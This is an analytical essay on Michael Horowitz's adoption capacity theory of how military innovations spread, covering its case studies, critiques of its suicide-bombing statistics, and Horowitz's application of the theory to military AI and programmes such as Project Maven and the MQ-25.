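# Horowitz's Adoption Capacity Theory and AI's Effect on Military Power

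## What adoption capacity theory says

Adoption capacity theory is an account in international relations of how new ways of fighting spread from one military to others and who gains power when they do. Michael C. Horowitz, an American political scientist, named the theory in his doctoral dissertation and set it out in full in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that two features of an innovation largely determine how far it spreads and how it alters the balance of power, meaning the distribution of strength among states. These are how much money a military needs to adopt the innovation and how much the military has to change itself to do so.

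The theory explains why few militaries copy an innovation well, even though rivals tend to learn of it at about the same time and have every reason to copy what works. In the 1930s, the French army had information about the armoured warfare that Germany was developing, but it still prepared for a slow, defensive war like the last one. Inventing something first doesn't guarantee that a military will use it well either. Between 1850 and 1880, the French navy was the first to develop shell guns and the first to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. *Power and Arms* (Larsen, 2018), a University of Bergen master's thesis that follows Horowitz's book closely, recounts that the French could not agree on how to fit the new ships into a naval strategy and never overtook Britain.

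### What spreads, and from when

Horowitz studies major military innovations, which he defines as large changes in how leading militaries fight, designed to turn their resources into power more efficiently. A new technology alone does not count. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he gives as the standard example the use of aircraft carriers as mobile airfields, which two navies had to learn after the ship itself existed. Because a change only has to be designed to improve efficiency, one that falls short still counts, and he avoids building into the definition the success he wants to explain.

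Diffusion is the spread of an innovation from its first user to others. For ordinary products, it tends to follow an S-shaped curve, in which a few risk-takers adopt early, most users follow quickly, and the rest adopt late. Many military innovations never get past the early part of that curve.

To compare cases, Horowitz uses what he calls the demonstration point, the moment when a first user's action makes an innovation's full potential reasonably clear to everyone else. From then on, other states could reasonably be expected to react. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. The demonstration point can come long after the hardware appears. British tanks fought at Cambrai in 1917, but only the German campaigns of the Second World War showed what tanks, radios and aircraft could do together. Larsen describes the years between as an incubation period.

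Suicide bombing, which Horowitz treats as an innovation by non-state groups, was also tried before it spread. Anarchists and Japanese kamikaze pilots used versions of it decades before the Lebanon attacks of the early 1980s. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) still begins its count with the Lebanon attacks, which included the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut on October 23, 1983, because they made the method famous.

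### Financial intensity

In the theory, financial intensity means the resources a state must mobilize to adopt an innovation. It depends mainly on the unit cost of the hardware. The suicide bomb is at the bottom of the scale, and Horowitz repeats a much-cited estimate that one costs $150. Any group that wants to use the tactic can afford it, so money cannot explain why most groups never did.

The other factor is whether the technology also has a commercial market. Horowitz counts technology that does as less financially demanding than technology that only militaries develop and buy. Stealth technology has a fundamentally military purpose, so a latecomer cannot get most of it from civilian suppliers and has to repeat much of the research at its own expense.

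Costs can also fall as an innovation ages. The first nuclear weapons took an enormous national effort. As information circulated and more scientists gained nuclear experience, the weapons became less expensive to develop, and a state could spread the spending over many years and still gain a significant capability. Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* quotes the book's conclusion that this decline "opened the door to new adopters."

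### Organizational capital

The second variable, organizational capital, is harder to define. It is a military's capacity to change its doctrine, education and training. Horowitz took the idea from business research, where it refers to the intangible strengths a firm draws on when its industry changes. A student's *Book Review* in the *Yale Review of International Studies* quotes his description of it as "a virtual stockpile of change assets."

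The same business research explains why the stock matters more for some innovations than for others. A sustaining innovation improves what an organization already does, and large, experienced organizations handle these well. A disruptive innovation requires new routines and threatens people whose standing depends on the old ones. Studies of disk-drive and semiconductor makers found that leading firms often handled disruptive innovations badly, partly because their expertise kept them from seeing the promise of the new method and filled the firm with people who had reasons to resist it. Horowitz expects the same pattern in armies and navies.

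Horowitz measures organizational capital in three ways. One is critical task focus, or how an organization defines its main job. An organization that defines its job by a goal can change its methods much more easily than one that has confused the goal with a favourite method. Horowitz's example of this confusion is the US Army in Vietnam, whose attachment to overwhelming firepower led it to judge success by body counts and made counterinsurgency harder to learn. In the book he contrasts the Army with the Marines, who define their objectives more broadly. He codes this measure from militaries' internal documents.

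Another measure is how much a military spends on experimentation, which Horowitz determines from budgets. A military that pays people to try out unfamiliar ideas should be better prepared when one of those ideas turns out to matter.

The last is organizational age. Horowitz measures a state military's age from its most recent regime change or defeat in a major war, and a terrorist group's age from its founding. As an organization ages, it adds layers of decision-making, each of which can block a change, and its members build careers on particular skills. A lost war can remove much of this. Because organizational capital refers to the ability to change, which long experience often reduces, a new group with no record may have more of it than a famous and experienced one.

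If the only evidence that a military had enough organizational capital is that it adopted the innovation, the theory is circular and explains nothing. Horowitz therefore insists on measuring capacity in the period just before the innovation appears, but it is unclear how well his measures do this. By his own account, the evidence on experimentation by terrorist groups is anecdotal. Critical task focus is also hard to observe, so his assessment of these groups relies mostly on organizational age.

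### Requirements and capacities

Both variables apply to innovations and to states. An innovation requires a certain amount of money and organizational change, and a state has certain resources and a certain ability to change. The requirements are the same for every state at a given time. The higher they are, the more slowly the innovation spreads and the fewer states try to adopt it. A particular state's attempt succeeds when its capacity exceeds both requirements. Extra money does not make up for a shortage of organizational capital, at least in the short to medium term.

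Prices show how much money an innovation requires. To estimate the organizational requirement, Horowitz uses the organizational capital of the first military or group to adopt the innovation as a benchmark. Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that launched the first suicide-bombing campaign, was founded in 1982 and carried out its first suicide attack that November, before it had any settled way of operating. From this he infers that suicide bombing requires a high level of organizational capital and suits young groups. This benchmark is practical but risky, because a first mover may have traits that had nothing to do with its success.

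### What a state can do

According to Horowitz's dissertation, also called *The diffusion of military power*, a state can respond to a rival's innovation by adopting it, countering it, forming alliances or shifting toward neutrality. States can combine these responses.

A state may adopt only part of an innovation, as Brazil and Argentina did with the new naval technology in the early and middle twentieth century because that was all they could afford. A state that counters an innovation uses other means to make it less effective, and these are sometimes very cheap. Serbian forces, for example, used camouflage against the American-led air campaign over Kosovo in 1999. A state can also form an alliance with the innovator or against it. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American protection instead and accepted obligations to the alliance in return. A state that moves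 toward neutrality scales back its foreign policy so that the innovation matters less to it.

Some states can adopt a military innovation but choose not to. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could have raised a mass army on the continental model. Its leaders decided against it because they thought a large land war in Europe unlikely, had allies to rely on, and feared that conscription would cause unrest at home. Capacity explains little about that decision. Horowitz's theory covers what states are able to do, and he uses threats, geography and domestic politics separately to explain what they want.

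### Who gains power

Two predictions about the balance of power follow from the theory. The first is that expensive innovations favour states that are already rich. Horowitz said in a 2010 interview with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that such innovations "tend to help the rich get richer" (*Special Abu Muqawama Q&A*). If a new way of fighting requires costly ships or aircraft, the states that can buy them pull further ahead.

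Innovations that demand extensive reorganization give the first mover a longer advantage, because a rival can buy equipment faster than it can retrain its officers and rewrite its doctrine. They also endanger the dominant military, because the routines that made it dominant now hold it back while "newer and more nimble actors" move in. Horowitz's example in the interview is blitzkrieg, the German combination of tanks, aircraft and radio that defeated France in 1940.

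Under this second prediction, when an innovation demands major organizational change, much depends on who reorganizes first. A challenger that does so before the leading power gains a long-lasting advantage and can overtake it. If the leading power reorganizes first, the difficulty of reorganizing holds rivals back and protects its position for decades.

The speed of diffusion also affects the length and intensity of wars. An innovation that spreads slowly leaves one side much stronger, which can shorten a conflict. If it spreads quickly, both sides have it, and the fighting is likely to be more intense.

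Horowitz tests these ideas on four innovations that he chose to vary in cost and organizational demands. The ratings below are his, as the Yale *Book Review* reports them.

| Innovation | Financial intensity | Organizational capital required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few adopters; most navies countered, allied or dropped out |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | A wider gap between the major powers and the rest |
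| Battleships | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain after a period of inferiority |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Young groups adopted; leading older groups mostly did not, or did so late |

The main barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons was expense, because even a crude bomb is enormously powerful and a military does not have to remake itself to own one. Suicide bombing costs next to nothing, but it is organizationally difficult because a group has to recruit and train in a new way and loses members with every attack. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had succeeded with older methods, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda, which had almost no operational history, did. Horowitz supports the suicide bombing case with a statistical study of terrorist groups.

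The battleship case fits the theory less well. HMS *Dreadnought* and its successors, built around a uniform battery of big guns, were so much better than earlier battleships that they devalued existing fleets. As Chavez summarizes the argument, this helped a newer naval power like Germany, which had no large out-of-date fleet to rebuild or abandon. This persuasively explains why Britain's lead shrank, but it depends on what Britain had already spent on older ships, whereas the theory's two factors are the price of the new ships and the difficulty of reorganizing to use them.

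### The aircraft carrier

The carrier is the case that Horowitz returns to most readily, and it shows how the parts of the theory fit together.

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best navy in the world at using battleships, and it fitted the carrier into that role by planning to use its aircraft as spotters for the battleships, which would still do the main fighting. In the theory's terms, the Royal Navy had a narrow critical task and treated the carrier as a sustaining innovation, so no admiral had to give up his position.

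The American and Japanese navies instead treated the carrier as a mobile airfield whose planes would attack the enemy directly, far beyond the range of any gun. This was disruptive because aircraft became the main weapon and pilots took on the central role, while the battleship, and the careers built around it, moved toward a supporting role. American officers had debated air power through the 1920s and tested its possibilities in war games at the Naval War College, the sort of experimentation that Horowitz's second measure is meant to capture.

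*Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (Van Tol, 1997), a comparison written for an American military journal, also found that carrier aviation succeeded in the US Navy and did rather less well in the Royal Navy. It describes how technological, operational and organizational factors together shaped carrier aviation's development, so technology alone does not explain the difference between the two navies.

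The US Navy's shift from battleships to carriers was slow and messy, however. It was still building battleships when the war began. According to an article on disruptive innovation in Military Strategy Magazine, it ended that programme only after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when it cancelled the planned Montana class and the "gun-club" of battleship admirals lost its hold on the service. Another article in the same magazine, on the Pacific war, describes the use of carrier forces in 1942 as disjointed and often ineffective, and dates a coherent system to 1944, after repeated failures in battle. The US Navy may have entered the war with more organizational capital than its rivals, but it did much of its reorganizing during the war, which a measure taken before the demonstration point would not capture.

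After 1945 many navies could see what carriers did, and some bought or built them. Horowitz emphasizes that far fewer learned to fight with them as the Americans did, so the ships spread more widely than carrier warfare. Most countries found it wiser to invest in submarines and anti-ship missiles, ally with the United States, or stop competing. Because there were so few adopters, Horowitz relies on case studies and simple descriptive statistics here.

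The Soviet Union is Horowitz's most telling example because it had the money, as well as naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, yet it never built a carrier comparable to the American ones or seriously challenged American supremacy at sea. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of the book's Arabic edition in an Emirati magazine, attributes this partly to a mismatch between what running a carrier-centred navy demanded and what the Soviet navy could do as an organization.

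The same record can also be read as Moscow countering the carrier, partly by choice, and countering is one of the responses Horowitz lists. The National Interest's *History Proves Russia Is Really Bad At Building Aircraft Carriers* stresses that the Soviets preferred submarines and cruisers, and that their Moskva-class helicopter carriers were mainly for hunting submarines, not for projecting air power as American carriers did. The article also describes technological and logistical problems with the Moskva class that reflected wider weaknesses in the Soviet defence industry, so inability and preference probably both played a part. It is hard to tell from the outcome alone how much each mattered.

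## Objections to the theory and its evidence

Horowitz ran his main statistical test on suicide bombing because hundreds of terrorist groups could have adopted it, whereas few states have operated aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. His most persistent critics have focused on that test.

### The suicide bombing study

Horowitz began with 823 groups from a terrorism database covering 1968 to July 2006. He kept those that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, since such databases also pick up groups that formed for a single attack or never really existed. This left 233 groups, 41 of which had used suicide bombing. He counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, so the Provisional IRA, formed in 1969, is 37 and Hamas, formed in 1988, is 18.

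He then ran logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with one factor while the others stay fixed. With age as the only factor, the coefficient was −0.066, so each extra year of age was associated with about 6 percent lower odds of adoption. When he added the groups' motivations, where they came from and whether they had ties to al-Qaeda, the coefficient shrank to −0.048, or about 5 percent lower odds per year. Both results were statistically significant.

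Nearly all of this effect comes from the 75 groups that fought for explicitly religious aims, 69 of them Islamic. In its first five years, a religious group had a predicted 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting suicide bombing. The chance fell to 27 percent by year 15 and to 15 percent by year 22. For other groups, it never rose above 7.5 percent in the first five years, and the effect of age was not significant.

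Horowitz explains the split by arguing that a suicide bombing campaign takes know-how that a group can't easily pick up from news reports, and that religious networks passed it along. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, it sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite their theological differences. Groups with ties to al-Qaeda were also more likely to adopt suicide bombing. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a group's age, the theory's own variable, mattered mainly for groups that also had the right contacts.

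The study also weakened a rival explanation, the political scientist Robert Pape's well-known argument that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing. Pape had looked only at groups that used suicide bombing. Horowitz also included groups that didn't, and found that nationalist or separatist aims did not predict whether a group adopted the tactic.

### Size, age and founding date

Gilli and Gilli (2014) reworked the analysis in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that the suicide bombing case does not support the theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli answered him point by point in *Authors' Response*.

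Critics first objected to Horowitz's use of age to measure an organization's rigidity. He borrows the term "disruptive innovation" from Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who wrote about the troubles of large firms, not old ones. Christensen gave examples of young firms that handled disruption badly and old ones that handled it well, so the critics thought size was a better measure. Horowitz replied that Christensen's focus was "theoretically irrelevant" because the theory draws on a wider body of research, especially Rebecca Henderson's study of firms that made equipment for printing circuits onto chips. He saw no theoretical reason to expect size to matter.

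Gilli and Gilli pointed out that Henderson's argument concerns "large established firms." They also found that Horowitz, in a footnote to his 2010 article, allowed that larger groups might be less likely to adopt disruptive innovations and said that nobody had the data to check. The accompanying main text leans toward the opposite view, so Horowitz had left the question open and the critics had good reason to test it.

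They sorted the groups into four sizes, from under a hundred members to more than ten thousand. If large organizations are rigid, the bigger groups should have adopted less often. Instead, size either made no difference or made adoption more likely, depending on the model. Horowitz objected that these bands are too coarse, since a group of 100 and a group of almost 1,000 share a band. He suggested that a group might have to be large enough to mount a campaign and still small enough to change. But his own reanalysis gave much the same result. A large group also has more recruits to draw on, which could hide the effect of any rigidity, so the size test is weak evidence either way.

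The problem with age is more serious. Horowitz calculates age by subtracting a group's founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year gets an age of 23, while one that formed in 2005 and lasted one year gets an age of 1. Neither had time to develop a bureaucracy. The measure therefore reflects when a group formed, which could matter for reasons unrelated to flexibility. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after September 11, 2001. Those attacks and the war on terror that followed may have produced groups that wanted to use suicide bombing from the start.

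Horowitz had partly anticipated this. His 2010 article listed how old each adopting group was when it first used the tactic, and noted that the early adopters were often young too. In his reply, he said the core prediction had always been that groups founded before 1981, when suicide attacks first appeared, should be less likely to adopt them than groups founded later. He also tried another measure of age, accounted for the last year each group was active, and dropped groups that had disappeared before 1987.

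Gilli and Gilli argued that this changed the theory from one about an organization's internal traits to one about the period in which it operates. Suppose one group operated from 1977 to 1987 and another from 1987 to 1997. Both lasted ten years, but the later one saw the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas and had far more chance to imitate them. If only the later group adopts their methods, exposure explains the difference as well as flexibility does. Gilli and Gilli welcomed Horowitz's new tests as a way to deal with exposure, but said the tests still couldn't distinguish groups more able to adopt from groups more eager to.

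The critics have the stronger argument, and Horowitz's own data support it. Groups listed as 5, 15 and 22 years old in 2006 formed in 2001, 1991 and 1984. All of these dates fall after the first use of suicide bombing, so a dividing line at 1981 can't explain why the predicted chance of adoption drops so steeply between them. Horowitz could argue that a group formed in 1984 had already settled into its habits by the time it learned of the tactic. To test that, he would need the group's age when it learned of the tactic, and its age in 2006 is a poor substitute.

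### Capacity or motive

The study also assumes that all terrorist groups should be interested in a tactic with a reputation for working. Horowitz reasoned that they are always at war and, unlike states, can't retreat into neutrality. If he is right, a group that didn't adopt suicide bombing probably couldn't. The critics saw no reason to think that all 233 groups were equally interested in it. They argued that because the study doesn't measure motive, it counts every group that didn't want the tactic as one that couldn't use it, which makes the theory look stronger than it is.

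They argue instead that groups turn to suicide attacks when a powerful enemy makes ordinary tactics ineffective. They measured this with an index of the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups that faced more mechanized armies were more likely to use suicide attacks. When the index was included, the theory's key variable was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level in seven of nine models.

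According to Gilli and Gilli, Horowitz's reply criticized the index but did not address the assumption about motive. He argued that most suicide attacks hit stationary targets such as bases and police stations, and that the number of tanks a country owns has little to do with how well it guards them. He also pointed out that the data end in 2001, just before the decade in which suicide bombing was most prominent. Finally, he argued that it was unsurprising to find terrorists facing strong armies, since terrorism is a weapon of the weak.

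The critics conceded that the index was imperfect but defended it. An army with many armoured vehicles can use some of them to protect buildings, and they found that 76.7 percent of suicide attacks struck security or political targets, which are usually well defended. They left out later data because several threatened countries had raised military spending after 2001, which would have confused cause and effect. For the same reason, they also ran the analysis with figures from 1981, before the first attack. Weakness can't fully explain the use of suicide attacks, because 192 of the 233 groups never used them.

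They also said that errors in the index would only make them underestimate its effect. That is true of random errors, but highly mechanized states might differ from others in some way that the analysis missed. A non-significant result does not show that age has no effect, because a modest effect would be hard to detect with only 41 adopters.

The FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, reportedly tried and failed to adopt suicide bombing. This gives Horowitz some support, since it suggests that wanting the tactic is not enough. The Provisional IRA is harder to interpret. Horowitz notes that the group judged an operation's success partly by its own members' safety, so a tactic that required one of them to die was a poor fit. But it is unclear whether a group that values its members' lives this much can't adopt suicide bombing or doesn't want to. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio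 Sánchez-Cuenca argue that the group feared losing public support if it killed civilians. Horowitz answers that it could have aimed at military targets, as the Tamil Tigers mostly did.

Culture may also affect adoption. Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, argue that organizational capacity only partly explains the spread of suicide bombing. In their account, a collectivist culture makes it easier for a group to recruit attackers, and so to adopt the tactic.

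Gilli and Gilli accept that organization constrains the spread of military innovations in general, and they drew on Horowitz when they found such constraints in their own work on drones. They deny only that he has shown this for suicide bombing. That is still a real loss for the theory, because suicide bombing is the only one of his four cases that combines a very low financial cost with high organizational demands. Carrier warfare is both expensive and organizationally demanding, so it is much harder to tell whether money or organization held a navy back.

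### Threats and alliances

States' reasons for wanting a weapon vary even more. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. South Korea began a nuclear programme and gave it up once the United States extended its nuclear protection. The Yale *Book Review* uses both examples to argue that threats and alliances may decide who adopts an innovation, and that a state which wants one badly enough will get it.

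Horowitz answers in his book that threats may help predict which states try to adopt an innovation, but not which of them succeed. He adds that threats are hard to observe directly, so scholars are tempted to infer them from the adoption they are trying to explain. He also claims only that capacity is a necessary part of the explanation, not that it is sufficient.

North Korea is a weaker objection to the theory than it first appears, because Horowitz rates nuclear weapons as organizationally undemanding and their cost had fallen a great deal by the time North Korea built them. But the case shows how much a state can stretch its financial capacity. States typically spend between 1 and 10 percent of national income on their militaries, as the *Book Review* notes, so two equally rich countries could differ tenfold in the money available to their militaries. If a serious threat makes one of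 them spend ten times as much, its financial capacity depends partly on its motives, and capacity and motive are no longer separate explanations.

Capacity can also influence motives. A government that expects to fail may never try, and from the outside this looks like a lack of interest. Counting which states attempt an innovation therefore can't show whether capacity or motives explain their choices. That would require evidence of what leaders wanted and what they thought their militaries could manage, as with Britain's decision against a mass army.

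### The danger of circularity

The *Book Review* also warns that the theory may infer capacity from success. It traces the problem to the business research behind the theory, where analysts can measure a firm's organizational capital as what remains after subtracting the value of its physical assets from its total stock value. Horowitz guards against this problem by requiring researchers to measure capacity before the innovation appears.

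This is the right rule, but Horowitz doesn't always follow it. Most of the young religious groups in his statistical study did not exist before suicide bombing appeared, so he could not have measured their capacity in advance. Age fails as a predictor among non-religious groups, so for them he turns to critical task focus. He suggests that the Tamil Tigers adopted suicide bombing partly because they had an especially broad view of strategy, and that Fatah, the older Palestinian movement, adopted it late partly because its skill at hijackings and assaults had narrowed its view of its task. Both explanations could be true, but the statistical study doesn't measure critical task focus, and it is easy to call a group broad-minded once one knows that it changed. The Provisional IRA is a better example, because its criteria for a successful operation come from its own documents and don't depend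 on what it later did about suicide bombing.

The *Book Review* also points out that an old organization may have survived because it adapts well. In that case, age would be a sign of flexibility, the opposite of what Horowitz assumes.

Adoption, the outcome the theory explains, is also a matter of degree. Horowitz's standard for adopting carrier warfare is demanding, and the *Book Review* asks why France, which operates a smaller carrier with catapults, shouldn't count as nearly successful. The theory also doesn't predict how much of an innovation a state will acquire. The reviewer points out that the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, which tells us very little about their relative power.

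### Whether innovation adds power

Horowitz's definition allows for innovations that disappoint, but his predictions about who gains power mostly assume that successfully adopting one makes a military stronger. Kendrick Kuo disputes this in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, arguing that innovation can leave a military worse off.

In Kuo's explanation, a military service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Senior officers bet on a radically new capability to close the gap, and they cut back traditional capabilities to pay for it. When war comes, the new capability can't do the job alone, the loss of the old ones leaves the service vulnerable, and units have to relearn methods they had given up.

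His leading example is the British army. Britain and Germany both developed new kinds of armoured forces between the world wars. The Germans combined tanks with infantry and artillery, whereas the British built armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help. The British brigades did badly in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, cites the same case to warn that fascination with new things leads militaries to neglect older ones that still work. Kuo also studies American air forces before the Korean War and the US Army's "pentomic" division, a 1950s design for fighting on a nuclear battlefield that the Army soon replaced.

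The British case is a problem for adoption capacity theory because the army had enough capacity to reorganize and used it to carry out a bad idea. Horowitz could reply that Britain never adopted the innovation that Germany demonstrated in 1940, only a similar but inferior one. But if only the version that won counts as the innovation, then the definition of innovation again depends on success. Three historical comparisons can't show how often innovation backfires, though they do show that a military's ability to change doesn't guarantee that it will choose the right change.

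Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) gives several reasons to expect such mistakes in the US military, including a "can-do" culture, rivalry between the services, and programme managers who exaggerate what a system will do in order to win funding.

Matthew Tattar, who teaches at the US Naval War College, argues that the advantages of innovation disappear too quickly in wartime for militaries to rely on them for victory, and that a flexible organization usually matters more, according to New Books Network's summary of his book *Innovation and Adaptation in War*. This supports Horowitz's emphasis on organization but casts doubt on long first-mover advantages. The Signal (2025) illustrates Tattar's argument with the war in Ukraine, where both sides now have drones. But Horowitz would also expect cheap hardware to spread quickly. An enemy rapidly copying an innovation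 that required new doctrine, new training and a different kind of officer would be stronger evidence against his theory.

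## How Horowitz applies the theory to AI

Horowitz built his theory on innovations that had already shown their potential in a war or an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he applied it to AI, which had not yet done so. He dealt almost entirely with narrow AI, systems built for a limited task such as recognizing objects in drone video, because he expected these to matter most to militaries over the next two decades.

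Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Each is an enabling, or general-purpose, technology, which improves many other technologies and is not itself a weapon. AI can steer a drone without a human operator, sort through large amounts of information, or help commanders coordinate an operation. These uses differ widely in cost and in how much they would change a military, so AI can't have a single rating under the theory, as the aircraft carrier does.

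In 2018, no use of AI qualified as a military innovation in Horowitz's sense. In his view, AI in warfare had not even reached the stage of the first tanks in the First World War. He therefore had no demonstration point and no first adopter whose organizational capital could serve as a benchmark. Instead, he adapted the theory into three questions: how AI might change the character of war, which organizations could use it, and how fast it would spread.

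### War, organizations and diffusion

Horowitz uses "the character of war" to mean the dominant way of fighting in a given period. He expected AI to speed up fighting, even if humans still made the final decisions about lethal force. Since the Second World War, advanced militaries have bought fewer and more expensive weapons, on the theory that quality wins battles. If algorithms could coordinate large numbers of cheap drones and sensors, those expensive weapons could become vulnerable, and AI might "help bring quantity back into the equation." In the near to medium term, though, he thought the best use of AI might be to improve the equipment that militaries already had.

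The effect also depends on who has the technology. The machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of World War I.

Horowitz's historical model for organizations is Prussia. Every European country gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. To do something similar with AI, a military would need people who understood both operations and algorithms, and it would have to promote them. Promoting them could threaten the groups that now have the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz also draws on Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, which shows that militaries often imitate stronger ones even when this does not suit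 them. A small air force might keep buying a few advanced crewed aircraft because the leading powers fly them, even when swarms of drones would serve it better.

The theory uses an innovation's cost to predict how fast it will spread, but cost is harder to determine for AI than for a ship. Horowitz's example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version that flew itself could look identical from the outside because only the software would differ. Software spreads more easily than hardware, but creating this kind of software takes a great deal of hardware. Developers train an AI model by running huge numbers of calculations on specialized computers, and more complex models require more computing power. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it.

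Cost could therefore either concentrate AI or spread it. If only the richest companies and states can afford to train advanced models, everyone else will have to obtain them through trade, agreements between governments, or theft. If computing becomes cheaper or developers publish their work, many more states can take part. Horowitz pointed to Google's 2015 public release of TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems. The Modern War Institute at West Point argued similarly in 2026 that, because ideas about algorithms cross borders so easily, the advantage lies in computing infrastructure, talent and the organizational capacity to adopt AI quickly.

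### Two scenarios

Horowitz could not tell whether the most important military uses of AI would come from civilian technology, so he worked out what would follow in either case.

| | Dual-use AI | Military-only AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the technology | Companies and universities, with military adaptations | Specialized defence research, much of it secret |
| Speed of diffusion | Fast | Slow, through espionage or imitation of what rivals can observe |
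| First-mover advantage | Short | Longer |
| Who gains | Many states with advanced information economies, if they use AI well | Mainly the United States, China and Russia, with possible shifts among them |
| Historical analogy | Competition in steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century | Stealth technology, as an extreme case |

In the dual-use scenario, companies around the world have their own reasons to copy each other's advances, and governments can use the results. Horowitz suggested that firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers. He therefore saw limits in the popular comparison with the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes.

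If everyone has similar algorithms, the advantage goes to the military that designs its forces, training and plans around them. Horowitz's extreme example is the Battle of France in 1940, when both sides had the equipment for blitzkrieg but only the Germans had worked out how to fight that way. States that can't stay ahead in quality may also try to win with more machines.

The military-only scenario depends on complex systems being hard to copy when their parts are classified or not for sale. An algorithm that helps run a battle has no obvious civilian counterpart. Image recognition has many, but in war it needs extra protection against hacking and deception. In this scenario, most countries fall behind, but the order among the great powers can still change. China's military might gain an advantage in Asia if it developed battle-management algorithms sooner than the United States or was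 more willing to use them. Horowitz expected even military-only AI to spread more easily than stealth, which has been unusually hard to copy.

Horowitz saw a danger of racing whether AI diffuses slowly or quickly. When diffusion is slow, states fear that a rival will gain a lead they can't close, and when it is fast, they have to hurry just to keep up. A rival's progress in AI is also much harder to measure than its progress in building an aircraft carrier, so governments may assume the worst.

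### Project Maven and the carrier drone

Two American programmes show how organizational demands can differ between uses of the same technology. Project Maven began as an effort, with Google's help, to automate the analysis of military drone video. Horowitz considered it easy to adopt because it was a sustaining innovation. It sped up work the military already did and took no prestige away from anyone important.

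The X-47B was an experimental drone that could autonomously take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. A stealthy, armed successor could have taken over missions that naval pilots fly. The Navy instead funded the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker that refuels crewed aircraft in the air. Horowitz attributed this choice to bureaucratic resistance and warned that people might look back on it as an early sign of American decline. The decision resembles the British navy's early use of the carrier to support its battleships.

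A simpler explanation is money. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) traces how officials reduced their ambitions for the X-47B's planned successor. In 2011, they wanted a drone that could conduct surveillance and strikes in heavily defended airspace. In December 2012, the Pentagon council that approves such requirements made affordability the top priority and shifted the emphasis to surveillance where air defences were weak. According to the study, the change "appeared to be budget-driven."

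The Navy had money for some kind of carrier drone. It planned to spend more than $2 billion on the tanker between 2017 and 2021, according to the GAO, the congressional audit office. But a stealthy strike aircraft could have cost much more, so the planned spending doesn't show that bureaucratic resistance was the deciding factor. The two explanations also overlap, because what a service gives up when money is short partly reflects what it considers its main job.

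The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects the MQ-25 tanker to enter service in 2029, four years after the original date, and that a developmental aircraft first flew in April 2026. Navy officials call the MQ-25 a "pathfinder" for carrier drones with other missions. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that the Navy was preparing to send it to a carrier for the first time and that the programme was considering wider roles. The tanker may still lead to the kind of aircraft Horowitz wanted, but much later.

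Jake Steckler finds a similar contrast across the US military in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, published by GovAI in August 2026. He draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian experts. He finds that AI is playing a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but expects it to spread less easily in physical autonomous systems, for technical and operational reasons as well as organizational ones.

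A programme can also change so much that its original label no longer fits. Maven was first used to sort drone video. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how, by the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command was using Claude, a commercial language model, through Maven. The ease of adopting the early version is therefore weak evidence of how hard the later one would be to adopt.

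### Small rich states and the leading power

Horowitz expected AI to appeal especially to rich countries with small populations or high labour costs, such as Australia, Canada and many European states. Because these countries struggle to recruit soldiers, they have good reason to replace people with machines. He cites Mick Ryan, an Australian general, who argued that AI and robotics together could help a country overcome the limits of a small population. Israel was already funding AI to predict rocket launches and analyse video.

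How much these countries gain depends on how far machines can replace soldiers. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on uncrewed warfare, argues that Western nations are too confident that machines, rather than masses of people, will govern future wars, and attributes this partly to cultural bias. Horowitz's reasoning also suggests that if AI spreads quickly and numbers become decisive again, a small state may no longer need a large population but will still have to compete with countries that have far more factories.

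Horowitz thought the leading military, in this case the American one, faced the greatest risk, as the theory predicts whenever an innovation demands major reorganization. It may believe it is still ahead until a war proves otherwise. The risk applies in both scenarios, since either kind of AI could require major reorganization.

Horowitz identified a risk for the United States but did not forecast its decline. He listed reasons for optimism, including research agencies that connect new technology to the armed forces and much experimentation within units. In 2018, he worried that spending on AI did not match what American leaders said about its importance.

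### What would count against the argument

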